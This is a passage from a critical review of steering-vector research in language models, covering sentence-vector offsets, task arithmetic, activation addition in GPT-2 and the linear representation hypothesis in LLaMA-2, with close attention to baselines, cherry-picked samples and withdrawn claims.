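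Subramani and colleagues checked whether the vectors merely stored the words. They scrambled the tokens of the book sentences and generated gibberish from random tokens. Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the scrambled ones and worst for gibberish, so the vectors rely on what the model learned about English. But storage capacity also matters. They estimate that a sentence of 128 words takes 896 bytes as plain text, while the vector takes 1,536. Halving the number of dimensions in the vector lowered the score to 83.3.

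High recovery therefore shows that a single vector can control text very precisely, but it gives little information about concepts. Most of the vector space may not correspond to sentences. When Subramani and colleagues drew 24 vectors at random from a distribution fitted to 4,000 real ones, only five produced a full sentence.

Their sentiment experiment does concern a concept. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews, averaged each group, and changed the sentiment of a new sentence by

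z' = z + λ(m_target − m_source)

where z is the new sentence's own vector, m_target and m_source are the two averages, and λ sets the strength. They added z' after the attention step of layer 7, at the first position only.

They tried ten strengths from 0.25 to 10 and plotted accuracy against BLEU with the original sentence. They judged the results comparable to those of the autoencoders, including Shen and colleagues'. Methods borrowed from machine translation did much better, though on a different test set. The Yelp scores appear only in the plot, without exact figures.

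The printed examples show how much the strength, λ, matters. At λ = 1, seven of the ten sentences are unchanged, including all five positive ones. "The taste is excellent!" stays the same at 1, turns into repetitions of *bitter* at 1.5, and becomes "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Adding the full difference between the averages therefore often leaves the result too close to the original sentence to change the output, as also happens with word vectors.

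Exact scores exist for 19 other style changes from the StylePTB benchmark, with λ set to 0.25. The measure, BLEU-1, compares single words with those of a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The method beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 on 7 of the 12 tasks for which both have a score. It scored 0.774 against GPT-2's 0.263 for emphasizing an adjective, but 0.478 against 0.836 for changing a sentence to the past tense.

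These figures lack an important baseline, the score for returning the input unchanged. One task moves a phrase from the front of a sentence to the back. An unchanged sentence would contain nearly all the right words and score close to 1, while the method scored 0.819. Since several Yelp sentences did not change even at four times this strength, some of the high scores may come from near-copies of the input. Linzen's ONLY-B baseline serves the same purpose for word analogies.

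The step from this experiment to later steering is short. During generation, the activation h at the chosen layer becomes

h' = h + z + λ(m_target − m_source)

Without z, this is the general steering formula h' = h + c·v, where v is a difference of averages, as in contrastive activation addition. Both methods leave the weights unchanged and usually modify activations in a middle layer.

Subramani and colleagues' method still differs from the later ones in two ways. It averages vectors found by optimization, whereas the later methods record activations while the model processes a text. The optimization took up to 500 steps per sentence, so the 200 example sentences could take 100,000 steps, and every new sentence needed its own search. Subramani and colleagues also used the offset to rewrite a known sentence and didn't test whether it would steer the continuation of an ordinary prompt.

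Shen and colleagues had already avoided the optimization, because their encoder computes a sentence's vector in a single pass. By 2022, one method could compute the vector quickly and another could intervene in an unmodified transformer. Activation addition combined the two to continue a prompt rather than rewrite a sentence. This made steering easier to use and greatly reduced the computation it required, but the operation itself was largely familiar.

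### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, published in December 2022, applied the same arithmetic to a model's weights. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get a task vector τ:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original
θ_new = θ + λτ

A negative λ should make the model worse at the task. Adding several task vectors should make it good at several tasks.

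Changing a layer's weight matrix shifts its output by an amount that depends on the input, while a steering vector adds the same shift every time. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding λτ to W changes the output from Wh to Wh + λτh. The two methods are equivalent only when the weight change is to a layer's bias, the constant that it adds to every output.

To make a larger GPT-2 less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called the task vector, from the original model. The share of toxic texts among 1,000 samples fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the toxic share only to 1.8%. This is a good test of the steering claim because it includes a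 random control, a comparison with a simpler method and a check for damage to general language modeling.

They also tested analogies between tasks. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled examples, they combined

τ_Yelp sentiment = τ_Amazon sentiment + (τ_Yelp text − τ_Amazon text)

The last two vectors come from training on each site's unlabelled text. The natural baseline is to use the Amazon sentiment model unchanged on Yelp, which corresponds to returning b in a word analogy. Ilharco and colleagues reported this baseline in both directions.

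| Model size | Target | Amazon or Yelp model alone | Task analogy | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yelp | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Base | Yelp | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Large | Yelp | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Small | Amazon | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Base | Amazon | 90.8% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Large | Amazon | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The analogy always beats the baseline, but only by 0.1 to 1.9 points. Part of this small gain could come from tuning, because the analogy has two adjustable strengths, one for the sentiment vector and one for the other two vectors. Setting them to 1 and 0 gives the baseline. Without the baseline's 95.0% for comparison, the analogy's 95.1% accuracy would look like strong evidence for the arithmetic.

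*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) later attributed the success of task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector affects the model mainly on its own task's inputs. This is close to the identity claim for steering vectors, but applied to weights. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) still includes the analogy formula among the operations that a theory of task vectors should explain.

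The table gives the year each method first appeared. "Training" covers only what a user must train or optimize beyond an existing model of the required kind.

| Method | Source of the vector | Place of intervention | Training | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image arithmetic | Averages of latent codes | Latent code | None | 2015–2016 |
| Radford and colleagues | One unit, found with a classifier | State of a recurrent network | Classifier to find the unit | 2017 |
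| *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* | Difference of average sentence vectors | Sentence vector | None | 2017 |
| Shen and colleagues | Difference of average sentence vectors | Sentence vector | None | 2019 |
| Dathathri and colleagues | Gradient of an attribute model, recomputed for every token | Stored keys and values | Small classifier, or none with a word list | 2019 |
| Subramani and colleagues, recovery | Optimization for one sentence | Activations | Up to 500 steps per sentence | 2022 |
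| Subramani and colleagues, sentiment | Difference of averages of optimized vectors | Activations | Up to 500 steps per sentence | 2022 |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Fine-tuned weights minus original weights | Weights | Fine-tuning for every task | 2022 |

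## Activation addition in GPT-2: its tests and its novelty claim

Activation addition first appeared in May 2023 in a post on an online forum for AI safety research, then in a paper that August. The authors tested it mainly on GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers. In their best-known example, the prompt was "I hate you because". Without steering, the model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." When they added a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate", it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

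### From two prompts to a steering vector

The method needs two short prompts that differ in the desired property. Turner and colleagues run the model on each one, record the activations just before a chosen layer, and subtract the second set from the first. They multiply the result by a strength c and add it to the activations of the text they want to steer. For position t in that text,

h'_t = h_t + c(h⁺_t − h⁻_t)

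where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations of the two prompts. The added vector differs from position to position, and it covers only as many positions as the longer prompt has tokens.

The authors added the "Love" − "Hate" vector before layer 6 with a coefficient of c = 5. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so they added a space after "Love" to give both prompts the same number of tokens.

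| Position | Token in the steered text | What the method adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | marker that opens every text | nothing, because both prompts open with the same marker |
| 1 | I | 5 × ("Love" minus "H") |
| 2 | hate | 5 × (space minus "ate") |
| 3 and 4 | you, because | nothing |

A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at "H", which comes before "ate", can contain little about hatred in particular. Most of the contrast with hatred must come from position 2, where the method subtracts the activation at "ate" from the activation at the space after "Love". "Love − Hate" therefore refers to two different vectors, neither of which is a clean difference between two concepts.

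The authors found that adding "Love" worked better if they also subtracted something, even just a space. A forum reader tested this by rating samples without knowing which vector had produced them. The reader judged the sample from "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the sample from the pair more loving 12 times. One of the authors replied that pairs had worked better in early tests, but did not have an experiment at hand to cite.

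The additions can be very large. The "Anger" − "Calm" vector is about as long as an ordinary activation, and the authors multiplied it by 10. If the vector is at right angles to the original activation, the new activation has a cosine of 10/√101 = 0.995 with the added vector and only 0.10 with the original. At this strength, the method replaces the activations for the text's first words more than it shifts them. Word analogies have the opposite problem, because the sum usually stays too close to *king*.

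That raises the possibility that steering is just an indirect way of inserting words into the prompt. To test this, the authors took the fixed token vectors of "Anger" and "Calm" and added their difference at layer 20, but the completions were no angrier than usual. Activations recorded before layer 2 worked some of the time, and those recorded before layer 20 worked best, even after the authors adjusted for length. The processing in the earlier layers therefore contributes to the effect. But the model also reads a prompt by running it through those layers, so the steered model might still behave much as if it had read the word "Anger".

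### Selected examples and published failures

The opening example about love was the best of 30 samples. The authors said so in a footnote to the post, explaining that they wanted a striking change without profanity. For the post's other examples, they chose the best of three. In the paper, Turner and colleagues print the same example but describe their samples as coming from "one run of top-3 sampling", which doesn't match the post's account.

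They also tried different prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, and left out one of 12 chosen vectors because its first three samples were unimpressive. They disclosed both choices and made all three samples for each remaining vector available. They asked an outside researcher who didn't know their sampling settings to pick new ones for the unsteered model, and the examples still worked. The examples are good evidence that steering can work, but they don't show how often a new pair of prompts will work.

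The failures are more informative about the identity claim, that a vector is the concept it is named after. Adding the vector "Anger" − "Calm" made the model's output angry, but a vector of similar length made from the same words in lower case had little effect. If the first vector simply represented anger, capitalization shouldn't matter so much. Another vector, made from a pair of sentences, led the model to write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Small changes to those sentences made it work much less well, and the authors didn't know why.

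The effect of a vector's strength was just as hard to predict. "Anger" − "Calm" still gave fairly coherent text at a strength of 2,000, while a vector about weddings produced broken sentences at 100. GPT-2 rescales its activations before each layer uses them, so a huge vector need not do more harm than a large one, but this doesn't explain why the wedding vector broke the text and the anger vector did not.

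The authors also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model write in French. Adding "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" made it write that an "appelle" is a mare. A reader later had some success with the smallest GPT-2 by combining activations from many sentences that began in English and ended in French. The model switched to text that looked like French but made little sense. One author tried the same additions on GPT-2-XL and found that its French was not very coherent with or without steering. Steering cannot give a model a skill it lacks, so the failure may be partly due to the model's poor French.

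Turner and colleagues tried to make the model follow every mention of a goose with a special phrase, but it produced nonsense. They include this attempt in the paper's table of failures, along with "Love" on its own and the overly strong wedding vector. The table does not include the French vector.

### The wedding vector

Most of the measurements on GPT-2-XL use one vector, the activations for "weddings" minus the activations for a space. The perplexity ratio in the table is the steered model's perplexity divided by the unsteered model's, so a value below 1 means steering made the text easier to predict.

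| Test | Layer and strength | Texts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | all 48 layers in turn, 1 | 200 continuations of one prompt for each layer | no steering | wedding words in over 90% of texts at the best layer, about 2% without steering |
| Perplexity | layer 16, 1 | 300,000 web documents, half of them with a wedding word | no steering | lower on text about weddings |
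| Steering or prompting | layer 16, 1 | sentences about weddings and about other subjects | the word "weddings" in front of each sentence | ratio of 0.875 against 0.890 on weddings, 0.994 against 1.132 on other subjects |
| Retained knowledge | layer 16, 1 | 29,774 general-knowledge sentences with a missing word | no steering | negligible change |

The first result, which looks very strong, comes from a single prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", which the authors originally picked because it gave the model an opening to mention weddings. With five other prompts, wedding words appeared only when the authors added most of the vector's 1,600 numbers, while fewer were enough with the first prompt. A later version of the paper contains a broader test with many topics and 1,000 continuations for each. Another language model judged whether each text was on topic, and at a strength of 2 the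 share of on-topic texts rose by 5 to 25 percentage points. This effect is real but much smaller than the one for weddings.

The 90% and the evidence that steering does no harm also come from different layers. The vector produced the most wedding words at layer 6. In the post, the authors had tried every layer on two GPT-4 texts, one about the wedding industry and one about shipping. Adding the vector before layer 9 made the shipping sentences noticeably harder to predict. Only layers 10 to 17 improved prediction of the wedding text without hurting prediction of the shipping text, and the remaining tests use layer 16. A reader who combines the table's rows could easily conclude that one setting produces the 90% and does no harm.

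Counting topic words can also reward incoherent text. The authors compared adding a wedding vector at the start, middle and end of the prompt, which produced an average of 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words. The end scored highest, but only the start and middle gave coherent text. With the vector at the end, the model's most likely next words after "said" included "party", "ceremony" and "photographer", which make no sense there. The authors reported this and used the start of the prompt in their other examples.

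Perplexity is a better measure because it uses text already written by people or another model. Turner and colleagues chose layer 16 based on tests on the GPT-4 texts, so the 300,000 web documents were new data, and a lucky choice of layer cannot explain the result there. But they count a document as related to weddings if it contains at least one of nine words, such as "wedding" or "bride", so a vector that does little except make these words more likely would pass the test.

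There is some evidence that the vector mostly promotes the word it was made from. For the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the paper breaks down the total change in the model's predictions by token. The word "wedding" accounted for 0.781, and the next-largest contributor, the start of "bridal", for 0.024. The paper takes this as a sign that the vector is well targeted, which it is. But promoting "wedding" with a vector made from "weddings" is a much smaller achievement than activating a general concept of weddings.

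Turner and colleagues compared steering with a prompt to find out whether steering differs from inserting a word, and they found that it does. The comparison is a weak test of which works better. They acknowledged that nobody who wanted text about weddings would simply put "weddings" in front of it, and that an instruction would be the natural choice. Yet they cite "our superior results over prompting" as evidence that steering may bring out abilities that prompts cannot.

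The authors included a control that many steering experiments lack, replacing "Anger" − "Calm" with a random vector of the same length. At a strength of 1, the random vector had no visible effect on the text. At 10, it changed the text in odd ways, such as calling Shrek "she", but left it about as coherent as before. On dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. This supports the steering claim by ruling out the idea that any large disturbance makes GPT-2 angry. Random vectors are an easy control, though, because they resemble no real text. Testing differences between unrelated pairs of words would have shown how much of the effect depends on the meaning of "Anger" and "Calm".

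A test on restaurant reviews gave a more mixed result. The authors sampled 100 positive, 100 neutral and 100 negative reviews of one buffet in Las Vegas and steered with a vector for "worst" minus a space. Negative reviews became easier to predict, as intended, but neutral and positive ones also did from layer 4 onwards, though to a smaller degree. The vector may have encoded something like "this is a review" as well as a negative opinion.

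The knowledge test is large, but it checks only the mild wedding vector, so its finding that steering leaves knowledge intact doesn't cover the method's best-known examples. When the authors varied the strength at layer 16, values above 3 began to damage predictions. Some of the best-known examples used strengths of 5, 10 and 15, with other vectors and layers, and the authors acknowledged that some of these probably reduced the model's abilities.

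### Sentiment, toxicity and the claim to the best results

The paper's claims changed over several versions. In one, Turner and colleagues report state-of-the-art (SOTA) results, meaning the best published so far, on reducing toxicity and turning negative text positive. This version must be later than the August 2023 original, because it includes tests on LLaMA-3, which Meta released in 2024. In another version, hosted on a co-author's website and labelled as the one for the 2025 ICLR conference, they describe their control of toxicity and sentiment as "substantial (but not SOTA)".

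Both versions contain a sentiment test. The model is given the start of a film review and should continue it with the opposite sentiment. A classifier then judges whether it did. The rival methods change next-token probabilities during generation rather than activations. FUDGE does this with a trained classifier, PreADD with a contrasting prompt, and language model arithmetic (LMA) by combining the predictions of several models.

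| Method | First version, to negative | First version, to positive | ICLR version, to negative | ICLR version, to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, OPT | 17.5% | 44.5% | | |
| No steering, LLaMA-3 or 3.1 | 13.8% | 41.7% | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Activation addition, OPT | 43.2% | 56.4% | | |
| Activation addition, LLaMA-3 or 3.1 | 26.8% | 66.9% | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Prompt | 30.7% | 36.5% | 26.5% | 24.6% |
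| FUDGE | 53.2% | 55.1% | 36.7% | 30.2% |
| PreADD | 63.1% | 62.4% | 42.0% | 33.9% |
| LMA with a classifier | | | 47.1% | 45.9% |

The claim to the best result compares activation addition's 66.9% on LLaMA-3 with PreADD's 62.4% on OPT, an older model. On OPT, PreADD did better than activation addition at both the change to positive and the change to negative. However, activation addition produced much more fluent text than PreADD. For the change to positive on OPT, its perplexity was 21, compared with 67 for PreADD and 9 without steering.

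The rival figures also came from another paper, by Jonathan Pei and colleagues, who used different sampling settings. Turner and colleagues tried to reproduce the unsteered OPT results, found that OPT turned reviews positive far more often than Pei and colleagues had reported, and used their own higher figures for OPT. Their method therefore started from a higher baseline than its rivals, which makes the final percentages hard to compare. The prompt baseline was also weak, because it turned fewer reviews positive than no prompt at all.

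Turner and colleagues searched a grid of layers and strengths, usually layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20. If they tried every whole number, that makes 19 × 18 = 342 settings. They acknowledge that their statistics on this search are incomplete, and their note on it doesn't mention separate data for tuning, so it's hard to judge the risk that the best setting did well partly by luck.

The ICLR version reports results for the competing methods on the same base model, with activation addition applied at layer 6 and a strength of 3. Activation addition still clearly beats the prompt and the unsteered model. It ranks fourth of seven methods for negative sentiment and third for positive, and its text has the highest perplexity in both directions.

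Activation addition's effect on toxicity depended on the dataset. On RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of openings that tend to provoke toxic text, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, while the best rival method reached 0.090. On posts from the message board /pol/, it lowered the score only from 0.323 to 0.305 and raised perplexity from 19.3 to 48.0. All five rivals reduced toxicity more on these posts, and the best reached 0.205.

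The authors explain that their method had at first seemed to achieve the best results, but that stronger methods had since appeared and standardized tests did not show a consistent advantage for it. PreADD was already in the earlier table, so newer methods are only part of the explanation, and the better comparison from standardized tests was at least as important.

They also weakened other statements. In the abstract, they had claimed control while preserving performance on unrelated tasks, and they now write "while sometimes preserving" that performance. They changed "effective" to "sometimes effective" in the conclusion and removed "Without Optimization" from the title. They deserve credit for these corrections, but anyone who cites the paper for state-of-the-art results is citing a claim that its authors have withdrawn.

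### What the authors claimed to be first at

In the post, the authors acknowledge that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream. They claim to be the first to find such vectors "without using machine optimization", such as stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. The word "machine" matters because they still searched for prompt pairs by hand and for layers and strengths on a grid.

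On this narrow reading, the claim seems to hold against the earlier methods. Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent, and Shen and colleagues used an autoencoder trained for the purpose. The closest challenge is a 2023 paper by Merullo and colleagues, which the post describes as parallel work and which also used no optimization. They recorded the vector that one part of a model adds when it turns *Poland* into *Warsaw*, and used it in another context to turn *China* into *Beijing*.

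The post's list of related work is long. The authors call Subramani and colleagues' paper the most related work and describe its results as "highly similar to ours in many ways". They also discuss Plug and Play Language Models, vectors optimized to edit facts, directions from linear probes in a model that plays Othello, and prompts made of trained vectors. A separate part on image models includes Tom White's warning that a smile vector also makes faces look less masculine unless the examples are balanced by gender, because the women in his data smiled more often. One of the authors took this as a sign that careful comparisons can isolate a property. The warning applies at least as much to a vector made from two single words, because there is no set of examples to balance.

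Turner and colleagues also discuss word vectors at some length. They reprint the two-dimensional plot of countries and capitals and suggest that *king* and *queen* point to a "woman vector", but they don't mention the exclusion rule. They cite two of Mikolov's 2013 papers but none of the later criticism by Linzen, Rogers and colleagues, or Schluter.

Other passages in the post go further than the careful claim. The conclusion, for example, calls the method "a brand new way to interact with language models". Readers who skipped the related-work appendix would have seen this wording first.

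### The dispute on the forum

The commenter Dan H asked whether such posts could cover related work more thoroughly, and said that empirical papers usually mention ten or more related works. He had looked for the task arithmetic paper by Ilharco and colleagues and eventually found one sentence about it in a footnote.

Dan H's complaint was partly mistaken, because he had taken a break in the layout for the end of the section and thought the section covered only two works. Another commenter counted about ten, and one of the authors later counted 14. Dan H accepted the correction but still argued that, because task arithmetic was recent and similar, the authors should have explained how their method differed and preferably tested both on the same task. He also wondered whether the forum's readers could recognize progress made elsewhere, since one of them had just called activation addition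 the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen.

One defender replied that task arithmetic requires fine-tuning on a lot of data, while activation addition needs only a single pass through the model for each of two short prompts. That is a substantial practical difference, but it doesn't settle which method works better. Even a commenter on the defending side agreed that a reviewer could reasonably ask for a direct comparison, for example on toxicity.

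Another commenter made a broader objection. They praised the post as more thorough than almost anything else on the forum and agreed that it cited most of the relevant kinds of work, with the possible exception of controllable generation. But they saw all of this work as variations on one idea, in which a researcher finds a direction, by training or by averaging, and uses it to change the weights or activations of an image or language model. In the commenter's view, the authors had adapted well-explored ideas to a use they cared about, and phrases such as "a new way of interacting with LLMs" could mislead readers.

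The same commenter argued that averaging is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent. For linear classifiers, this is correct. Suppose a classifier starts with all its weights at zero and learns by logistic regression, the standard method, from equal numbers of examples with and without a property. If m₊ and m₋ are the average activations of the two groups and η is the step size, the weights after one step are

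w = (η/4)(m₊ − m₋)

This points exactly along the difference of averages. With one example on each side, that difference is the direction activation addition uses. The argument doesn't apply to the method of Subramani and colleagues, which searched for hundreds of steps through the whole model, so dropping that search was a real simplification.

One author replied that their work was very different from task arithmetic because it changes activations, not weights. They added a paragraph on the task arithmetic paper to the related work, moved references there from the footnotes, and removed the confusing layout. In the new paragraph, they explain that task arithmetic needs fine-tuning and refer to the general advantages of activation addition over fine-tuning. In a separate exchange, one author called task vectors exciting and said that activation additions might turn out to be less important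 if they only changed a text's style.

Turner and colleagues cite task arithmetic, Plug and Play Language Models, and Subramani and colleagues, and classify all three by how they obtain their vectors, but they include none of them in either version's sentiment results or in the ICLR version's toxicity results. The record therefore doesn't support the charge that they hid or overlooked their closest predecessors. The effort required partly excuses leaving Subramani and colleagues out of the comparisons. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out task arithmetic, because Ilharco and colleagues had already published toxicity results for a GPT-2 model five months before the post.

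## Claims of linear representation in language models

A steering test shows whether a vector changes the text, but not whether *king* and *queen* differ in the same direction as *man* and *woman*, which was the claim about word vectors in 2013. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) examined that claim for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Their formal account of the hypothesis is among the most cited.

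### Three versions and the last layer

Park and colleagues separate three versions of the hypothesis:

- Subspace: the offsets of all word pairs that differ only in one concept point in the same direction.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the probability of the concept from the activations.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

Measurement corresponds to the reading claim. Intervention combines the steering claim with much of the identity claim, because it requires other concepts to stay the same.

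The theory describes only the last step of a language model. Let h be the activation after the final layer, and γ(w) the fixed output vector of word w. The model gives w the probability

p(w | text) = exp(h · γ(w)) / Σ exp(h · γ(w'))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. For two words, the sum cancels:

log [p(*queen* | text) / p(*king* | text)] = h · (γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*))

If the subspace version holds, every offset from a male word to its female counterpart is a positive multiple of one direction r. The right-hand side is then proportional to h · r, so the measurement version follows. Researchers who use probes often want to know whether the text is about a woman, but h · r only measures the model's preference between *king* and *queen* as the next word.

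Steering needs a second direction, s. Adding c·s to h changes the log odds of *queen* over *king* by an amount proportional to c(s · r). For another concept with direction r', such as English-versus-French, the change in log odds is proportional to c(s · r'). The intervention version therefore requires s · r to be positive and s · r' to be zero for every concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender is causally separable from English-versus-French, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* all exist. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

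### The causal inner product

The directions r and s are generally different vectors. Suppose output vectors have only two numbers, with r = (2, 1) for gender and r' = (2, −1) for language. Adding r itself to h would increase h · r by 5 and h · r' by 3, so steering gender this way would also affect language.

The cosine of 0.6 depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we halve the first number of every output vector and double the first number of every h, all dot products stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the two directions are now (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Training depends only on the predictions, so it gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates.

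Park and colleagues choose the coordinates by requiring separable concepts to be at right angles. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept tells us little about the value of a separable one. This leads to their causal inner product, which replaces the dot product of two directions u and v:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. It gives how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. If the variances in the example are 4 and 1, with no correlation, then ⟨r, r'⟩ = (2 × 2)/4 − 1 = 0. The steering direction is s = Cov(γ)⁻¹ r = (0.5, 1), and adding s to h raises h · r by 2 and leaves h · r' unchanged.

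Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the output vectors (rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction) and then taking ordinary dot products. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension, or 4,096 for this model. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing. The proof that the formula turns r into s also assumes that, for each concept, there are 4,095 others that are separable from it and whose directions, together with its own, span the whole space.

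Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and steering vectors have the same number of entries but change in different ways when the coordinates change. Using probe weights as a steering vector, or the reverse, therefore requires choosing an inner product, and many papers do this without stating it.

### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

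Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts. They took the word pairs for 18 of them from BATS, the larger of the two main analogy sets, and used ChatGPT-4 to generate the pairs for most of the other concepts. They could use only words that LLaMA-2 encodes as a single token, which ruled out *princess*, for example. This left 63 pairs for plurals, 11 for male and female words, and only 4 for pronouns and their possessives.

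For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the other pairs in the same relation and measured how far the pair's own offset extended in that direction. Leaving out the pair avoids the inflation that Fournier and colleagues warned about. They then did the same for 100,000 random word pairs. The true pairs' offsets extended clearly further than the random ones in 26 of the 27 relations. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as *bus* and *seats*.

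This supports the idea of a shared direction, but random pairs are an easy control to beat. As with word vectors, the average offset from countries to capitals is the same however the words are paired, so the offsets of true and shuffled pairs have the same average position along that direction. Leaving one pair out at a time changes this only slightly. A comparison with random pairs can show that capitals lie in a certain direction from countries, but it gives little evidence that *Vienna* belongs with *Austria*. Park and colleagues cite Fournier and colleagues once to support averaging the offsets and once among papers that had observed linear structure in word embeddings. They don't mention the shuffled-pair control in either place.

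The test of the measurement version used 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia. The direction from French words to their Spanish translations separated the passages, and the gender direction did not. The passages were new data, but the test was easier than it looks. Because r is an average of offsets, h · r is proportional to the average log-odds the model gives a Spanish word over its French translation. A model halfway through a Spanish text will generally give Spanish words the higher probability. The result would be the same if the individual offsets pointed in quite different directions, so the test doesn't show whether they are parallel.

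For the intervention version, Park and colleagues added a multiple c of the gender vector s to h for prompts that LLaMA-2 would complete with *king*. The five most likely next tokens after "Long live the" changed as follows, where the underscore stands for a token that isn't a word.

| Strength c | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | King | Queen | queen | _ |
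| 0.1 | Queen | queen | king | King | _ |
| 0.2 | queen | Queen | _ | lady | king |
| 0.3 | queen | Queen | lady | woman | women |
| 0.4 | queen | Queen | lady | woman | women |

Here *king* is ranked against the whole vocabulary and still doesn't come first, so the result doesn't depend on excluding the input word. However, Park and colleagues could choose the steering strength, whereas the word analogy test adds an offset of fixed length. At higher strengths, *lady* and *woman* also rise, although "Long live the woman" is an unlikely phrase.

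The log odds of *queen* over *king* rose, while those of *King* over *king* stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the vector separates gender from capitalization. But it is not independent of the earlier test on word pairs. The change in the log odds equals

c · s · (γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*)) = c · ⟨r, γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*)⟩

which is c times the offset's position along r, the quantity that the earlier test measured (apart from leaving out one pair). The text's own activation h has dropped out, so the change is the same for every prompt, and testing more prompts would add nothing. Steering at an earlier layer is less predictable, because the later layers then process the changed activation.

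### Right angles between random concepts

Park and colleagues also checked whether separable concepts are nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. Most were, but some related concepts were not. The verb relations had larger inner products with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalization also had larger inner products with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns.

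The near-right angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Lee and colleagues trace this objection to a 2024 post by Satvik Golechha and Nandi, who found that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) added in a second post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, that whitening can produce the same result without causal separability.

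A short calculation shows why. Let x and y be two independent random vectors with d numbers each. After whitening, each number has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. Then

average of |x|² = d, and average of (x · y)² = d

A typical dot product is therefore about √d and a typical squared length is d, so a typical cosine is about 1/√d. For the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. This calculation does not depend on what the words mean, so differences between random words, and averages of such differences, give the same figure. Whitening should produce small cosines because it removes the correlations across the vocabulary that would otherwise make unrelated directions more alike.

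The objection does not affect other results. The larger inner products among related concepts still need an explanation, because random directions would rarely produce them. Offsets within one relation also align with one another far more than random offsets do. But the many small inner products are not good evidence that the causal inner product captures the structure of meaning.

The second post also covers a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Park and others extended the theory to more than 900 concepts arranged in hierarchies, such as mammals within animals. They represent a set of categories as a polytope, a shape such as a triangle or pyramid. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the right angles and polytopes "occur practically everywhere, even at places they should not". This is easy to see for polytopes, because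 any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle.

Lee and colleagues describe one result from the follow-up work as a response to the first objection. If a is the vector for *animal* and m the vector for *mammal*, then m − a is nearly at right angles to a. If a random vector z takes the place of a, the right angle disappears. But Lee and colleagues consider this contrast close to trivial. Since m and z are nearly perpendicular,

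(m − z) · z = m · z − |z|² ≈ −|z|²

which can't be zero unless z has no length. The random vectors would therefore have failed the test whatever the model had learned about animals. A fairer control would use real categories of similar size in the wrong hierarchy, such as *mammal* and *vehicle*.

### Vector arithmetic in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the arithmetic in the model's computation instead of its word vectors. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one example of a country and its capital and then asked for the capital of Poland. They converted the activation after each layer into next-word probabilities, as the model normally does only at the end. The most likely word was *Poland* in the middle layers and switched to *Warsaw* at layer 19.

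The switch came from the layer's feedforward network, which processes each position separately and adds a vector to the residual stream. Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and tested whether it would also turn other countries into their capitals. They used prompts with no mention of capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated until the model was about to write *China* again. They then replaced the outputs of the feedforward networks in the last six layers with the saved vector. They ran the same test for changing words to upper case and verbs to the past tense.

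| Task | Right word ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Upper case | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

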